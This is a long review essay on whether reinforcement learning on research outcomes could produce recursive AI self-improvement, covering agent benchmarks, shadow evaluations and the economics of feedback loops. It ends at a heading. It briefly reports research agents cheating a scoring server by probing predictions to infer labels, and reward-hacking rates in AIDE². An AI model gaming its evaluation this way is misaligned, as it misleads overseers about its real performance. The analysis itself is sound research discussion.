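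People also found the task difficult. Agreement between the researchers was only about 53% before discussion, and rose to 77% after they had talked and Baig and colleagues had removed the less certain and closer cases. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but others were about whether a method would work. Fan and colleagues found that quantum researchers sometimes made opposite choices between the same two proposals because they valued different things, such as novelty or broad usefulness. A developer who wants to train research taste therefore has to decide whose taste to use.

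Other studies compare models' judgments with what researchers did next. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a model generate 200 research ideas using only papers published before June 2023, then looked for similar papers from the following 30 months. Half the ideas came from a system that could search the earlier literature. These ideas were much more likely than the rest to resemble a later paper (81% against 42%), but a language-model judge gave the two groups almost the same average score, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas from the search system, those the judge rated more novel tended to match less influential papers or none at all (correlation −0.29).

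Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound new. But the test partly guarantees this result, because a truly original idea may resemble nothing published in the next 30 months. The model's training data also ran until December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the model seemed to predict. *IdeaTaste* (2026) addresses the first problem by having experts rate ideas that matched no later work, without telling them who wrote each one. The experts rated the AI's unmatched ideas as less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers, so originality alone does not explain the gap.

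*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) found a similar weakness in a small test with 26 pairs. Each pair contained the direction a paper's authors took next and a language model's quick rewrite of the original idea. One judge preferred the real direction 13 times and the rewrite 9 times. In another comparison, the judge gave more credit for novelty to a system that made bolder claims but had no way to check them.

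The two sides are partly talking about different judgments. Checking that a finding is correct is often easier than making it. A grader could confirm the flaw in the reasoning benchmark in an afternoon by testing a model with the questions hidden. Judging how much the finding matters is harder, because it depends on how many groups rely on the benchmark and what they will do once they stop using it. Graders can probably stay ahead on correctness for some time, especially if they can run code, but there is much less evidence that they can stay ahead on importance.

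Learning from hindsight narrows this gap only as fast as new outcomes arrive. A judge trained on papers through 2024 has learned what mattered when people did most of the research. If AI systems that do research change the field quickly, the judge's assessments will become outdated, and the evidence needed to correct them will take years to appear. Human judges would face the same problem, but unlike a fixed grader, they can change their minds when they see an unexpected result.

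## Whether skill on scored tasks carries over to open-ended research

Premise 5 is that skill gained on scored problems carries over to open-ended ones. A direct test would be to train a model on research rewards and then give it open-ended questions, but nobody appears to have published one. The closest results show transfer between scored tasks. For example, LM2LM succeeded on a type of model left out of its training.

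Most of the evidence about open-ended work concerns general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. Little is public about whether their developers trained them on research outcomes, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether skill on scored tasks carries over. If such a model fails at open-ended research, the reason could be that the skill doesn't transfer or that the model never had the relevant training.

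### A research problem with an exact score

Weak-to-strong supervision is the problem of training a capable model using only labels from a less capable one. It stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. A model with 0.5 billion weights predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and the agents had to use those predictions to train a 4-billion-weight model to do the same task more accurately than the small model.

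The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's performance, "ceiling" is the large model's performance after training on correct labels, and "method" is the large model's performance after training with the agents' method. If the small model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

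Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. In the example above, those scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy.

The comparison favors the agents in some ways. The researchers tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they could fit their methods to the test data. Some cheated by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose, which let them work out the correct labels for the cases they were least sure about. None of the researchers had predicted how the agents would cheat.

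Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the agents' methods also worked for judging mathematics solutions and computer code, adjusting only settings such as the learning rate. The best method worked on both. The other worked only on mathematics, because it relied on the large model's untrained judgments, which are much less accurate for code. The researchers also tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's own training system, with Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they got too little information from the model because they had it answer only "A" or "B" without reasoning first. They also conclude that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

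People supplied some of the research judgment too. In the most successful run, each agent started with a different, loosely worded research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the large model on its own predictions, and their best score was lower. But in less formal tests, the agents did much worse when they had to choose from a prepared list of specific ideas, and they also did worse with a fixed workflow. The agents were evidently good at turning a rough direction into a working method.

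Wen and colleagues suggest that research taste may matter less than variety, because agents can try many directions and keep whatever works. This is plausible when a score is available and takes little compute. Their other argument applies more directly to premise 5. If agents found a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, which is itself a scored problem, developers could use people's imperfect judgments to train a model on research that no program can grade, without the model copying the mistakes in those judgments. The uneven transfer of the agents' methods suggests that they are not yet that general.

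Anthropic's follow-up in August 2026 covered ten kinds of misbehavior in language models, each with its own benchmark. According to The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 improved the scores on all ten without making the models worse overall. Their best method beat the proposals of experienced human researchers within six hours on average. But the agents help only as far as the benchmarks reflect the real goal, and people still have to build and maintain those benchmarks.

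*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) provides stronger evidence of transfer between scored tasks. It describes AIDE², a system in which a research agent rewrites its own code and keeps the changes that improve its scores. The improvements carried over to four benchmarks that were not used to choose the changes, including one in weather forecasting. On another new set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although the system never selected for honesty. But the system improved the agent's code, not a model's weights, and every new task was still scored.

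### Redesigning a training algorithm

A score gives an agent less guidance when it is hidden and takes half a day to compute. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) tests agents under these conditions on ten research projects, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm, guided by a quick, approximate test. The benchmark then runs the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator that the agent cannot access scores the result.

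Chi and colleagues chose training algorithms because a better algorithm benefits every later model, including the one behind the next research agent. They argue that if self-improvement is to compound, most of the gains have to come from this kind of work.

Their scale gives 0 to a model that has learned nothing useful, 0.1 to the project's original algorithm and 1 to the best possible result. For anything better than the original,

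score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (new result − original result) / (best possible result − original result)

In one project, the original algorithm trains a model with RL, and the model then solves 17% of a set of puzzles. A new algorithm that raises this to 54.9% receives a score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.379/0.83, or about 0.51.

Chi and colleagues tested six systems at different levels of reasoning effort, in 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts (43%), the agent scored below 0.1, which means it made the project worse or produced no usable model.

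The average scores understate performance because a perfect score is unattainable on some projects. One project involves removing weights from a language model and then measuring its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A perfect score requires a perplexity of 1, which means predicting every token with certainty. Lowering the perplexity from 53.4 to 13.0, a very large improvement, earned only 0.42. The benchmark also has no human scores, so we can't tell whether people would do better in the same four hours. The number of attempts that made things worse is easier to interpret than the averages.

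Scores varied greatly with the type of change. Of the 263 submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 changed only how the training run was carried out, for instance by adjusting the learning rate or training for longer, and averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for instance by giving it a new objective, and averaged 0.226. Part of the gap arose because stronger systems tried to change how the model learns more often. When agents used more reasoning effort, the share of submissions that made such changes rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues conclude that extra effort mainly makes agents more willing to try these changes.

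Some of the highest scores came from methods that would not help a successor much. The agents that scored perfectly on the puzzles replaced RL with imitation. They generated many puzzles, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to copy those moves. This works only when the best move is already known or a program can find it. On supervised fine-tuning, the best of 29 attempts raised the share of coding problems solved from 12.7% to 13.8%, and almost none of the others improved on 12.7%.

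Chi and colleagues point out that the benchmark could also serve as an RL environment. Its scoring favors bold changes more than the rewards Si and colleagues used. A bold change that either scores 0.4 or fails completely has to succeed only a quarter of the time to earn as much on average as leaving the code alone, whereas a bold idea on Si and colleagues' pre-training task had to run more than 96% of the time. RL with this reward might therefore overcome the agents' tendency to avoid changing how a model learns. But each attempt can take 16 GPU-hours, so the 25,600 attempts in Lin and colleagues' cost example could take about 410,000 GPU-hours. The benchmark also has only ten projects, which is very few to train on.

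### Unpublished questions, graded by the people who studied them

Experts have to judge the answers to open-ended research questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this called a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

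Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference. One is about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other is about a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ in kind from what the model was given before.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, using the OpenClaw agent framework. It had $3,000 for running language models, further credit for GPUs, and full web access. It could also get reviews of its drafts from a second agent and from outside AI reviewing tools.

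The reviewers rejected both papers. The personas paper got a 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the tables paper got a 1. The reviewers objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and nearly unreadable writing. Before the experiment, 12 of the study's coauthors estimated the chance of a "weak accept" or better, with a median of 30%.

The agents did much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed human help with only one software bug. Nine of 11 coauthors had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar gap inside the company, where agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

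The agents had initial ideas but failed at the steps that followed. Both reviewers said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches.

### Early commitment, weak backtracking and unused budget

The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables considered six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and did not change direction in the remaining 100-plus hours. Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial datasets, and dropped it when the test failed. They kept doing this and ended up with the least interesting hypothesis.

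Weak tests can eliminate good ideas. Suppose an idea's true gain equals the standard deviation between identical runs, and an agent makes two runs with the idea and two without it. The gain then equals one standard error of the measured difference. If the agent keeps only ideas whose measured gain is at least two standard errors, it will reject this one 84% of the time. An agent that tests six such ideas has a 35% chance of rejecting them all.

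The agents did not make good use of criticism. In 15 rounds of revision, the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They rarely used the option of starting again with a fresh copy of the model, with no record of the failed attempts. The agent working on tables instead wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. One of the human reviewers, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

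Both agents also managed their resources badly. They spent less than half of the $3,000, although they could check their spending at any time and had been told to use the rest. One declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another negative review.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent framework. This agent found more realistic data, but its experiments were again too small and it made no original contribution. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and left almost 100 hours unused, whereas the earlier problem had been spending too little, so the models' common problem was poor pacing.

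Newer models may still stop too early. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that improve AI systems, GPT agents spent a total of 8.7 to 11.9 hours on five research runs, while the agents with the two highest scores spent 23.7 to 37.5 hours. GPT-6 Astra built a simple system for software tasks in 1.7 hours but scored lower than the Claude and DeepSeek agents.

### How much two rejected papers can show

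Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written both papers, and they may have preferred their own approach because they had also answered the questions themselves. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. The coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early conclusions.

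The agents also worked under some disadvantages. The original researchers had much more time and compute, and the study did not test people on the same questions with a six-day limit. A fault in OpenClaw forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times, but their papers had much the same weaknesses. The instructions required a paper, so an agent that had found nothing useful could not just report that. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

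The human researchers provided the questions, so the agents never had to decide what was worth studying. This made the test easier in one important way than open-ended research normally is.

### Missing training or missing rewards?

These failures have two possible explanations. The models may have had little practice at research that lasts for days, in which case RL on such research would teach them what they lack. Or they may lack skills for which nobody has a good reward, and more RL on scored tasks would not fix the problem.

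The case for missing training is that most of the failures could be trained against without an expert's opinion.

| What the agents did wrong | A reward that could discourage it |
|---|---|
| Dropped ideas after weak tests | Success on tasks where the developer already knows which idea works |
| Kept patching a failed approach | The final score on long tasks where the obvious approach fails |
| Left time or money unused | The final score on long tasks with a fixed budget |
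| Ignored the page limit | An automatic check |
| Misjudged what was worth publishing | Only a grader's opinion |

There is some evidence that models can improve in these respects. Cai and colleagues trained small models on attempts at scored tasks, and the models learned to escape unproductive loops of edits. Claude Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning in the pilot runs for the shadow evaluations, and its literature reviews and writing were much worse than in the main runs. The weaknesses therefore depend partly on how a model works through a problem, which RL can change.

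Kirgis and colleagues add that a reliable judge of research quality could lead to quick progress through RL. The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the experts, but they mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. The study included no good papers, so it didn't test whether the AI reviewers could recognize one. A reviewer that gives every paper the same low score would be useless for GRPO, which learns from differences between scores.

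Missing rewards may matter because a score can give an agent a reason to keep trying, as well as measure its success. In a version of the nanoGPT speedrun run by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to reach a fixed loss. They start with the assurance that a better method exists, so if one idea fails, they have good reason to try another. The agent working on tables had no such assurance and decided that the problem was impossible. RL on scored tasks could teach a model to be more persistent, but if every training task has a solution, the model gets no practice at recognizing a question it should abandon.

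Scores can also encourage bad habits. Wen and colleagues' agents found several ways to cheat the server that scored their work. But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the shadow evaluations, where the agents dropped attractive claims that their experiments did not support. A model trained heavily on scored research might become more persistent and less honest.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the same team, leaves open how quickly targeted training could remove the agents' weaknesses. It predicts that work on scored tasks will speed up narrow kinds of progress, such as making AI systems more efficient, but will not lead to broad self-improvement. The shadow evaluations did not test this prediction. Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on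 open-ended research.

Each explanation probably fits some of the failures. Weak tests and poor pacing look fixable with more training, since they already lower the final score. Judging what is worth publishing looks harder to train. Even the best model on the TASTE benchmark often disagreed with experienced researchers, so a reward for that judgment would be unreliable.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

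An experiment could compare three copies of the same open model. Researchers would leave the first unchanged, train the second with RL on measured research results, and train the third with the same amount of RL compute on ordinary coding problems. The third copy is needed because any extra RL might make a model better at long tasks. All three would work on the same unpublished questions with the same tools and budget.

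Experts would grade the papers without knowing who or what wrote them. Some papers should come from human researchers who also had a week, to show what a reasonable grade is. An editor could rewrite every paper in the same format to hide differences in style. The researchers running the experiment would also count how often each copy abandoned an idea after a weak test, restarted from scratch or left its budget unused.

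If the copy trained on research got clearly better grades than the other two, that would show that skill on scored tasks carries over. If it managed its time well and ran proper tests but its grades were no different, measured rewards would teach good working habits but not the judgment that open-ended research needs. A fourth copy, trained on AI graders' scores, could show whether judged rewards can teach that judgment. If the AI graders scored its papers higher but the experts did not, the AI graders would be the obstacle.

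The experiment would need many more than two questions. Suppose the difference between two copies' grades on the same question has a standard deviation of one point. A true improvement of half a point would equal two standard errors with 16 questions, and the experiment would detect it about 80% of the time with 32. At $3,000 per attempt, running three copies on 32 questions would cost $288,000, not counting the GPUs, the RL or the reviewers' time. Finding 32 research teams willing to hold back a paper and spend days grading other answers to their own question may be harder than raising the money.

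## When the loop would sustain itself, and what has been measured

Premise 6 is that each round's gain makes the next gain at least as large. The experiments described so far offer little evidence about it, because each trained a researcher once and stopped. Economists have worked out what the premise requires, and measurements from inside AI companies now give some idea of how strong the feedback is.

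### Working out the gain ratio

A logarithmic scale makes the gain ratio easier to work with, because the gains from successive rounds simply add up. Suppose the first round raises the logarithm of a model's research capability by 0.2, which makes the model about 22% more capable. If the gain ratio is r, the second round adds 0.2r, the third adds 0.2r², and so on. When r is below 1, all the rounds together add

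0.2 / (1 − r)

With a ratio of 0.5, the gains total 0.4, so capability rises by a factor of at most about 1.5, however many rounds the developers run. At a ratio of 1 or more, the gains do not shrink toward zero.

| Gain ratio | Total improvement after 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.9 | 3.7-fold | 7.4-fold |
| 1 | 7.4-fold | None |
| 1.2 | 180-fold | None |

A loop with a ratio of 0.9 still makes the model more than seven times as capable, even though the loop is not self-sustaining. The ratio can change from round to round, so one that starts at 1.2 may later fall below 1.

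Only improvement that comes from the loop itself should count toward the ratio. In practice, developers also buy more chips and hire more people. Suppose those efforts alone would add 0.1 per round, and each round also adds half of the previous round's gain. The gains are then 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, approaching 0.2. Progress levels off at twice the speed it would have without AI's help. By then, dividing each gain by the one before gives a result close to 1, but the loop's own ratio is only 0.5. If the developers stopped adding chips and people, the gains would shrink toward zero.

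*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if each system in a sequence helps produce a successor that improves AI more efficiently than it does. Progress can speed up without this, even while each improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel or share their results.

### How long a round takes

A self-sustaining loop can still be slow. If each round's gain is 1.2 times the previous round's, the gain per round doubles about every 3.8 rounds. That takes almost four years if a round lasts a year, but less than eight months if a round lasts two months.

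Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this delay explicitly. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly an increase in AI research capability would raise research productivity if developers could use every result. χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the successor after testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, R is 0.75, so the effect of an improvement shrinks from one cycle to the next. When other inputs stay fixed, R passes 1 at the same point as the gain ratio.

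In the simplest version of the model, more money or staff makes progress faster but leaves R unchanged. However large the research effort, the gain from an extra improvement cannot grow faster than ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay before one improvement helps with the next. If R is 1.2 and the delay is a year, the limit is about 18% a year. Developers can raise this limit only by shortening the delay or raising R.

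Burtsev also simulates what happens if the current approach to AI has a limited number of discoveries left to make. The table shows how long the simulated AI takes to reach the thresholds for general human-level AI and superintelligence.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Highest value of R | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
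| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys and chose the other values to illustrate different outcomes, so the results are not forecasts. They still show that feedback far too weak to sustain itself can shorten the time to the second threshold, in this case by 22 years. In every simulation R eventually falls below 1 as discoveries run out, although a new approach to AI could raise it again.

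The loop can also span more than one company. Suppose an improvement in either of two labs leads to a further improvement 0.8 times as large in the same lab and 0.3 times as large in the other. Each lab's loop would die out on its own, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

### What sets the ratio

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the same threshold in quantities that companies could measure. Their main condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

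return to research × response of research to AI × response of AI to efficiency > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another.

- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency is high when developers need little compute to train a model of a given capability. This factor shrinks if good ideas quickly become harder to find.
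- The response of research to AI measures how much more research gets done when the available AI is more capable. It is low if the work has to wait for people or experiments.
- The response of AI to efficiency measures how much more capable a model becomes when its developers use better algorithms on the same hardware.

The product works like a gain ratio. If it is 0.5, a 1% improvement in efficiency eventually leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on. If it is below 1, progress in the model continues because the existing researchers keep working, but it slows unless other inputs grow. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises.

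Evidence from other industries suggests that the return to research alone is too low for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress required an ever-growing research effort. AI research could be different because the AI systems it produces can do more of the research.

### A rough estimate from existing data

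Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the values in the condition. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model typically gains 6.5 points when its training compute grows by a factor of about 2.7, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

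With these values, the product reaches 1 if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5). Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, so they conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough".

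The 9% estimate gives a product of about 0.56, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 2.5-fold a year, for the pre-training of large models, to tenfold, for all stages of training. They also think the staff's fourfold estimate is probably too high. Using other values in their formula gives the following products:

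| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | If AI doubled productivity | If AI quadrupled productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Threefold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Most combinations are well below 1, but the highest is above 1. The productivity figures are also averages since early 2025, and recent models may add more per point. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

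In a later note for METR, two of the paper's economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose". They think the most uncertain part is the effect of better models on algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How an accelerating loop could stall

Even a loop that passes the threshold may produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. The savings will stop by the time total compute has fallen by half. A component may also be close to its own limit. A GPU program that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. RL on research is particularly exposed to this problem because it trains models on the parts of research that are easiest to score.

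Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model in the nanoGPT contest. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost more at first, at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. METR measured a fixed agent, so the result does not show how much further a successor trained with those improvements would get.

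The loop could also keep accelerating but produce only narrow improvements. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish capabilities useful for improving algorithms from those useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only the first kind, so premise 6 could hold without premise 5. But the loop would eventually stall if better algorithms also required better judgment about what to study.

### Why more researchers may not help without more compute

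A company can run many copies of a trained researcher, but the copies share a limited supply of chips with the experiments they propose. If a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on waiting for experiments, a model that thinks and codes ten times as fast finishes it in 55% of the time, which makes research only 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast model could only double the speed unless it could run fewer experiments or ones that need less compute. Producing the rewards to train the researcher also uses compute, and can cost millions of dollars for a single RL run.

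How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. A researcher with better taste needs fewer attempts per success, and a good research world model can filter out weak proposals. But Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well labor can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labor and compute some teams get, then compare the teams' progress.

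Better algorithms may also need more training compute before they are useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, a loop with a fixed supply of chips would keep finding better algorithms but lack the compute to use them. However, they note that researchers may have found algorithms that help large runs more because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that work better in small runs.

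Over a longer period, AI could pay for more compute, because more capable models bring in more revenue that developers can spend on chips and data. This second feedback loop depends on the speed of construction as well as research. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and capacity grows by about 28% a year. Even if companies reached human-level AI with twice the compute it required, they would wait almost 16 years for enough to run superintelligence.

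### The argument for a software-only explosion

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that progress could accelerate even if the supply of chips never grew. It assumes that AI systems can eventually do every part of AI research, from choosing questions to training the next model.

1. Soon after such a system exists, its developers can run far more copies of it than there are leading human AI researchers, so progress becomes much faster.
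2. These researchers make AI software more efficient, and the same chips can then support more or better researchers.
3. Diminishing returns push in the other direction, because researchers find the easiest improvements first.
4. Historically, AI software seems to have improved faster than the number of researchers grew. If that continues, the feedback is stronger than the diminishing returns, and progress keeps accelerating.

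Forethought concludes that the first fully automated research systems might produce dramatically better successors within months.

Step 4 and the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' condition compare the same two growth rates. If AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles research effort, the other two factors in that condition multiply to 1, so only the return to research matters. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, the boundary between slowing down and speeding up. It would be about 2.1 if efficiency grew tenfold a year, and about 0.8 if efficiency grew 2.5-fold. Forethought's conclusion is therefore plausible but depends on a number that nobody has measured well. It is consistent with the finding that feedback is too weak today, because today's AI does only part of the research.

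Forethought considers two obstacles: the limited compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. It answers that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need in the past, so rounds could become shorter as the loop runs. This would help with both obstacles, but developers have usually used the saved compute to train larger models. A loop that needs larger models to keep improving might have to do the same.

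### The case for brakes

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Tülu 3, argues against a runaway loop in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI makes AI research up to 100 times as fast within a few years.

Lambert's main objection is that compute efficiency and the difficulty of writing code are not the main limits on research. Models can lower a loss through trial and error, but human researchers also study the data, build intuitions, and sometimes commit to a large experiment on a hunch. Small improvements to the loss would not have led anyone to try training GPT-3. He considers data especially important. With Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved mathematics and reasoning, which he calls a lucky find that a model could not have reached by gradual optimization.

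He also doubts that companies would let AI agents spend billions of dollars' worth of scarce compute, since most of it goes to reasonably certain improvements for the next model. He expects each change to have a smaller effect as AI systems become more complex, and he expects steady progress without an obvious acceleration.

A reader who thinks a software-only explosion is likely replied in the comments that *AI 2027* already assumes much of this. In the scenario, excellent automated coders make research only five times as fast, and the reader thought three times was more realistic. Larger speedups come only after AI surpasses people at AI research as a whole, including the messy parts. Lambert's description of today's research does not show that AI will never learn those parts. But the reply assumes that developers can train an AI to that level, and the evidence on research taste is the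 weakest part of the case for RL.

Lambert wrote in 2025 that progress was too closely tied to growing compute for a feedback loop to take hold. METR has since found that Anthropic's progress sped up considerably without faster growth in training compute, which weakens that point. So far, METR's findings fit better with his expectation that people and AI would do research together.

### Has anyone closed the loop?

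In the published studies of RL on research, the trained model has improved other models, usually much smaller ones, and in LM2LM it also relied on help from stronger models. None of these studies ran a second round, so there is no published gain ratio for this kind of loop.

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, come closer in scale. Their system at Amazon trained a language model with 30 billion weights to solve logic puzzles in a public Nvidia contest, with no human intervention between the initial setup and the final submission. Each round worked as follows:

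1. Eight identical agents started from the same model and code, which people had prepared and checked. One ran the unmodified recipe to measure random variation, and each of the others tried a different kind of change.
2. The agents edited the training data and code, ran the training on GPUs, fixed bugs and recorded the results.
3. Another agent collected the evidence, including scores from the contest's public leaderboard.
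4. A final agent used that evidence to rewrite the instructions for the next round.

| Round | Score on the system's own tests | Score on the public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final score of 0.86 put the system eighth among about 4,000 entries, just behind the best human entry at 0.87. In round 3, the agents raised their own test score sharply, mostly by improving on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The system detected this and changed its instructions for round 4 so that the agents would accept lower scores on its own tests if the leaderboard score improved. It could detect that its own tests were misleading only because an outside score existed. The system also used the leaderboard to guide its search, so 0.86 may overstate how well the final model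 would do on new puzzles.

This still isn't a closed loop. The agents that did the research did not improve, because the training was applied to a different model, which solved puzzles and did no research. Each round also restarted from the original model and carried over only a set of instructions, which makes the system more like AlphaEvolve than a sequence of better researchers. The leaderboard gains of 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 cannot provide a gain ratio either, since they measure puzzle-solving on a test with a maximum score.

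Shi and colleagues started again each time because, in an earlier version, specialized agents had built on one another's unfinished work. Unnoticed changes accumulated along with the intended ones, until it was impossible to tell which had helped. A research loop would face the same difficulty, because each model has to build on the results of the one before. Shi and colleagues also applied the system to models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but had no human results to compare with.

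*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) reports that improvement in loops of this kind often slows. One proposed explanation is that the diagnostic tests used to choose the next experiment stop revealing anything to fix, even though the model could still improve. The remedy is to change those tests as the model improves while keeping the final objective fixed. This might raise the gain ratio in some cases, but the system in the paper repeatedly fine-tunes a model on examples and does not use RL on research results.

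### What the companies report

The leading companies have better evidence about feedback, but their figures cover all uses of AI in research. They do not show how much of the benefit comes from models trained by RL on research outcomes.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI wants a more independent AI researcher by March 2028. The announcement describes which tasks the system can do but doesn't report how much its work improves the next system.

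Anthropic announced in the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if accurate, the figure would not be a gain ratio, because Claude could lead most of the work on small improvements and contribute little to the decisions that matter most.

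Measures of output are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies each researcher's effective output has more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier Anthropic staff survey because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in estimating their own speedup.

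In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The twofold threshold mattered because Anthropic had promised additional security and monitoring once AI doubled the speed of its progress.

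### METR's measurement at Anthropic

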